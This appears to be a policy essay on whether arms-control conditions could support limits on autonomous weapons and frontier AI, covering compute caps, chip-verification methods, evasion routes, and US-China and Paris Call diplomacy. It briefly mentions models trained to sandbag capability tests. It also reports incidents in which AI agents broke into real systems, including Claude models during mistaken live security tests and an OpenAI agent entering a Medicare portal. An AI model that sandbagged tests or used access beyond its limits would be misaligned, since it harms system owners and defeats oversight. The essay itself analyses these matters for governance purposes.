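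The first reason to doubt that the conditions hold is that few of the states leading the push for limits on autonomous weapons have many to give up, whereas many members of the mine ban had stocks to destroy. The closer precedent may be the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted at the United Nations in 2017. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has scrapped a warhead because of it.

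Countries that feel threatened would probably not join the treaty, or would later leave. Finland and Poland left the mine ban so they could use mines again, though mines are less useful than drones that resist jamming. Ukraine is unlikely to renounce such drones while Russia uses them. The treaty would then bind the states least likely to fight. Separate talks might also give Washington and Moscow an excuse to stop taking part in the CCW, the one forum on these weapons where they still meet with the treaty's supporters.

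How much this last objection matters depends on whether Russia and the United States would ever accept binding rules in Geneva. Their conduct in November suggests that they will not in 2028 either, unless they come to value the weapons differently. Supporters do not yet have to choose between Geneva and separate talks, however. Norway turned to separate talks on cluster munitions only after the CCW had failed to act, and still got a treaty. Supporters could spend 2027 and 2028 working out definitions with the armies that use these drones, and take the draft elsewhere if Russia or the United States blocks it. They would lose two years, and a treaty on weapons that target people would have to be finished before most of its likely members had bought them.

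## Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are rarely bought as weapons. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for ordinary tasks such as writing, programming and looking things up. But a model that can repair a hospital's software can also look for ways to break into it. Because they have both peaceful and harmful uses, frontier models are more like chlorine than like the SS-20 missile.

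No agreement could remove the models already in service. A model is a file of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. American inspectors who watched a crew crush a missile knew that missile was gone, but an inspector who watched a company delete a model could not know whether somebody had kept a copy. A limit would therefore have to apply to the models that companies make next, or to how people use the ones they have. This would be closer to a cap than a ban, and states have often capped weapons they were unwilling to abolish.

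### What an agreement could limit

The simplest thing to cap is the size of a training run, in which a company feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights until it performs well. Engineers measure the size in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any run above 10^26 operations, a rule that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a company knows the size of a run before starting it.

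Governments could instead limit dangerous capabilities. Testers would check, for example, whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the rule would forbid any model that helped too much. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. If they ask badly, or if the company has trained its model to do poorly on such questions, a dangerous model could pass.

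A rule on release would let companies build any model but require them to test it before offering it to the public. Outsiders can at least see when a company releases a model. The test has to come first because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. The rule would not cover a model that a company or an army kept for itself.

A limit on using AI to build better AI would be the hardest to write. Models already write much of the code at the leading companies. If they took over the research as well, capabilities might grow faster than governments could negotiate. Governments might require a person to approve every large experiment, or restrict the share of a company's chips that automated researchers may use. But a model that fixes a bug in training software is doing a little AI research, so it would be difficult to define which uses the limit covers. A person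 can also approve an experiment without reading the proposal, just as an officer can approve a target in a few seconds.

Training is the easiest stage for outsiders to detect, as test flights were for missiles with multiple warheads, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The trained model is a file that needs neither until someone runs it.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

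The most detailed proposals for verification therefore start with compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with locating the chips. Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could start this at once if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

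Chips might also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. However, if the owner extracts the key, another device close to the server can reply in the chip's place.

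Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory, much as Americans once watched the gates at Votkinsk. Chips that left before the counting began would be harder to trace.

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm that a data centre's declarations of its work are accurate, and also rule out undeclared work. The paper describes six ways to do this, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts.

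| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of the programs it runs | A rival may not trust the chip's maker, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
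| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing a site did, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Researchers still have to solve several technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | The method depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
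| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries may not accept the evidence |

Each method could in principle catch a violation alone, and a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat them all. But engineers have not yet built many of the devices or seriously tried to defeat them. Only whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering are close to ready. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of their methods to need years of research, though they think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

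The proposals try to avoid the transparency-security trade-off, since no company will hand its weights or code to a rival's inspectors. One idea is a small data centre that both governments have examined and guard together. It would repeat a random sample of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. If a company had faked a tenth of its records, checking 30 at random would miss every fake only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). This works only if the company cannot forge records that pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

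Secure chips could similarly help with tests for dangerous capabilities. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved, so testers could query a model without copying it. They would also compare digital fingerprints to check that the company later released the same model they had tested. But Scher and Thiergart concede that existing chips may not be secure against a determined government, and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

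### What a run of 10^26 operations needs

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 operations and a company wants to finish one in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The company needs 1.3 × 10^19 operations every second. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40 per cent of its maximum, or 4 × 10^14. The company then needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes.

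An installation of that size is hard to hide from an electricity company or a heat-detecting satellite. But the largest AI data centres draw far more than 45 megawatts, so a forbidden run could take place inside a legal site without changing how it looked from above. Inspectors would have to account for the hours the chips worked.

The run uses 32,000 chips for 2,160 hours (90 days), or about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips can supply 216 million chip-hours in the same period. If inspectors can confirm how 147 million of them, about 68 per cent, were used, too few remain for a violation. A country with two million such chips can supply 4.3 billion chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of them. Verification therefore gets harder as the industry grows, even if the limit stays the same.

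### What escapes the count

A company could also get under the limit, or make its run much smaller and harder to find. The table starts from the same run and chips.

| Change | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| The run takes a year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| A better algorithm needs a quarter of the operations | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| Both of these | 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts |
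| The original run, spread over 20 sites | 1,600 | 2.3 megawatts |

Better algorithms are the most serious problem, because a company that finds one can train an equally capable model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is well under the limit and breaks no rule. Governments could lower the limit every year or two, but each cut would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, or get better answers by letting it work longer on each question. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run and accept that a future agreement might have to cover these other uses of compute.

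Spreading the training over many sites would also be illegal under such a rule, but harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues design their methods to cover networks as well as single sites that use thousands of chips for months, which makes this kind of cheating more difficult. A state using 20 sites would have to hide all of them and the people who ran them.

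Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to restrict how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. If 128 chips serving customers produce 100,000 words or parts of words a second, at four bytes each, their output is less than half a megabyte a second. A cap of one megabyte a second would not interfere with that service. But chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a trillion weights at one byte each, a single exchange would take more than 11 days under the cap. A cheat who could compress the corrections a hundredfold would need less than three hours, so the method depends on how good compression becomes.

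Distillation is another way to avoid most of the compute. A company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this let the company match the stronger model with a tenth of the operations, it would need only about 3,200 chips for 90 days. The questions can look like those of ordinary customers.

Distillation probably does more to spread capabilities than to advance them. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can come close to that model but will find it hard to go much beyond it. A cap that held back the leading companies would therefore hold back their imitators too. But a holdout could acquire most of the members' capabilities without accepting any inspections.

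### Whether nuclear arms control is a useful guide

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, with AI chips in place of enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It describes one plan, Chips for Peace, modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits and restrict the supply of chips to everybody else.

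People who favour the analogy point out that the superpowers managed to verify limits on weapons that each considered essential, even though each expected the other to cheat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives an example from the INF Treaty. Inspectors told the banned SS-20, which had three warheads, from the similar SS-25, which had one, with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

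Fujimoto and Benz also describe ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Experts on both sides could agree on what a neutron count meant. Researchers can look inside an AI model, but they do not understand what they find well enough to prove to a rival that the model is harmless. Private companies build frontier models, and they may weigh risks differently from the governments that built nuclear weapons. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before the negotiators finished it.

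Critics whom Hatz cites add that a nuclear weapon has one purpose and AI has thousands. An inspector who finds a warhead knows it is a weapon, but 32,000 chips could be training a chatbot or something worse. They also doubt that governments agree about the danger. After August 1945 everyone understood what an atomic bomb did, but officials and scientists still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

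Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. Her clearest example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. Hatz reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast this with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers agreed to only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The researchers doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

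The arms control analogy seems strongest for chips and weakest for models. Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, but they can't detect a model by its radiation, as they can nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better precedent for checking what a company does with legal equipment, because its inspectors look for banned work in factories that make other things. But a data centre can switch to different work in a few minutes, much faster than a chemical plant can change its product.

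### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the governments that matter most, have started to talk about AI, but not about limits. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other private groups from exploiting the strongest models. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept their controls on chip exports out of those talks.

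Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system in Washington a few days later. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said that both sides had adopted the term. The Chinese government's version calls it the AI dialogue; ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

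Some commentators compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments have not publicly explained its purpose in any detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said as of mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

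Bessent was a little more specific before the next summit. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be useful but may be difficult. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that complex safety technology was hard to share without trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing tests for AI models carries a similar risk, since a good test for whether a model can attack a power grid also shows how to attack one.

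The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the understanding on military decisions but little on frontier models. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong rules meant to control or suppress the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xi has not publicly offered to restrict Chinese companies either.

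### The Paris Call and the accusations of distillation

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to let outsiders test their models "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents. They set no deadline and did not say how much risk would be too much. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

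The Paris Call includes companies, which the incident channel does not, and companies are usually the first to know that something has gone wrong. The two would work better together. For now, an American company that signed the Paris Call has promised to alert France and Canada, and the US government has promised to alert China, but nobody has defined the terms of either promise.

Relations between the American and Chinese industries have meanwhile got worse. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and no law forbids it as such, though OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers use their models to build competing ones. Chinese officials defended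 it in July as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had nearly caught up, while two people who know the Chinese companies thought it was one of several reasons.

The prospects for an agreement depend partly on who is right. If distillation explains most of China's progress, American companies could widen their lead by policing their customers better, and Washington would have less reason to bargain. If Chinese companies could do nearly as well without it, the American lead is less secure than it looks.

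### Whether the break-ins have been a political opening

The most likely political opening for an agreement on frontier models is a series of break-ins that companies disclosed during 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

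The dates suggest that the break-ins helped to produce the incident channel. Anthropic published its cases between 30 July and 9 September, and Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September. ChinaTechNews describes growing calls for stricter regulation in the weeks before his proposal. But American and Chinese officials had been discussing guardrails since May, so the break-ins probably did more to change the subject of the talks than to start them. Companies had reported that summer's incidents late, so one would expect the talks to turn to a reporting channel.

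Incidents such as the Medicare breach have not created pressure for a limit, partly because they did little harm. The Australian prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor. Governments called for a quick ban on chemical weapons only after Iraq's gas attacks had killed thousands. Baker and colleagues expect that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, might lead to rapid cooperation like that after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year after the crisis, but the first treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces came in 1972.

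The same incidents can also justify going faster. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American official who believes this will see every reported break-in as a reason to build a stronger model. Officials need frontier models, so giving them up would be harder than giving up blinding lasers, which they hardly needed.

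### The seven conditions

The table shows grades for three possible agreements as of December 2026, on the same scale as before. A rule on pre-release testing includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which companies would normally run before release.

| Condition | Cap on training runs | Testing before release | Limits on AI that builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low net military value | Absent | Partly held | Absent |
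| Leverage on both sides | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| A clear line | Held | Partly held | Absent |
| Violations visible at tolerable exposure | Partly held | Partly held | Absent |
| Necessary states inside | Absent | Partly held | Absent |
| Acceptance by forces and industry | Absent | Partly held | Absent |
| A political opening | Absent | Partly held | Absent |

The grades for value depend on what a state would give up. Under a cap on training, the leading country would lose part of its advantage in software, science and spying, and the country behind it would lose its chance to catch up. Some officials may also believe that whoever first builds a far stronger AI will dominate everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating would then exceed any reward for complying, and no inspection would be good enough. Testing before release takes a few weeks and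 some money. Neither government wants a Chinese or American model to help terrorists make a pathogen, so each gains something if the other tests properly.

Both sides have leverage but have not offered to bargain with it. China wants advanced chips. The best it can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second-tier chip, and on 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese customers' access to chips in foreign data centres. The United States has complaints about China's supply of rare earths. Baker and colleagues suggest a trade in which the United States might replace some of its bans with conditions if inspectors could confirm how buyers used exported chips. Chip companies could then sell more, which would give part of the industry a commercial reason to support verification, as the threat of lost exports did for chemical companies in the 1990s.

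The chance may not last. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can expect to keep its advantage and has little reason to accept a cap, much as its lead in multiple warheads hindered a ban in 1970. If he is wrong, American leverage will shrink as Chinese factories improve, and inspectors will have to count chips from another supply chain.

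A training cap sets the clearest limit, but as algorithms improve, developers will be able to build the models it is meant to prevent without exceeding it. The other two rules target the danger more directly but are harder to apply. Inspectors can see that a company has released a model, but not whether it tested the model honestly. An order to let AI run its own research leaves no outward sign, and the only evidence of it may be what staff remember.

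Getting the necessary countries to join looks easier than it did for mines, because the United States and China have most of the important companies and chips. An agreement between the two would cover nearly all the strongest models, at least for a few years. But both would have to want one, and so far they have agreed only to talk and to send alerts. The companies are also willing to discuss testing, as the Paris Call shows, but have not accepted a binding cap. Armed forces are unlikely to object to tests on products sold to the public. They would object strongly to any rule that covered their own models, and a rule that exempted those models would leave out the ones a rival fears most.
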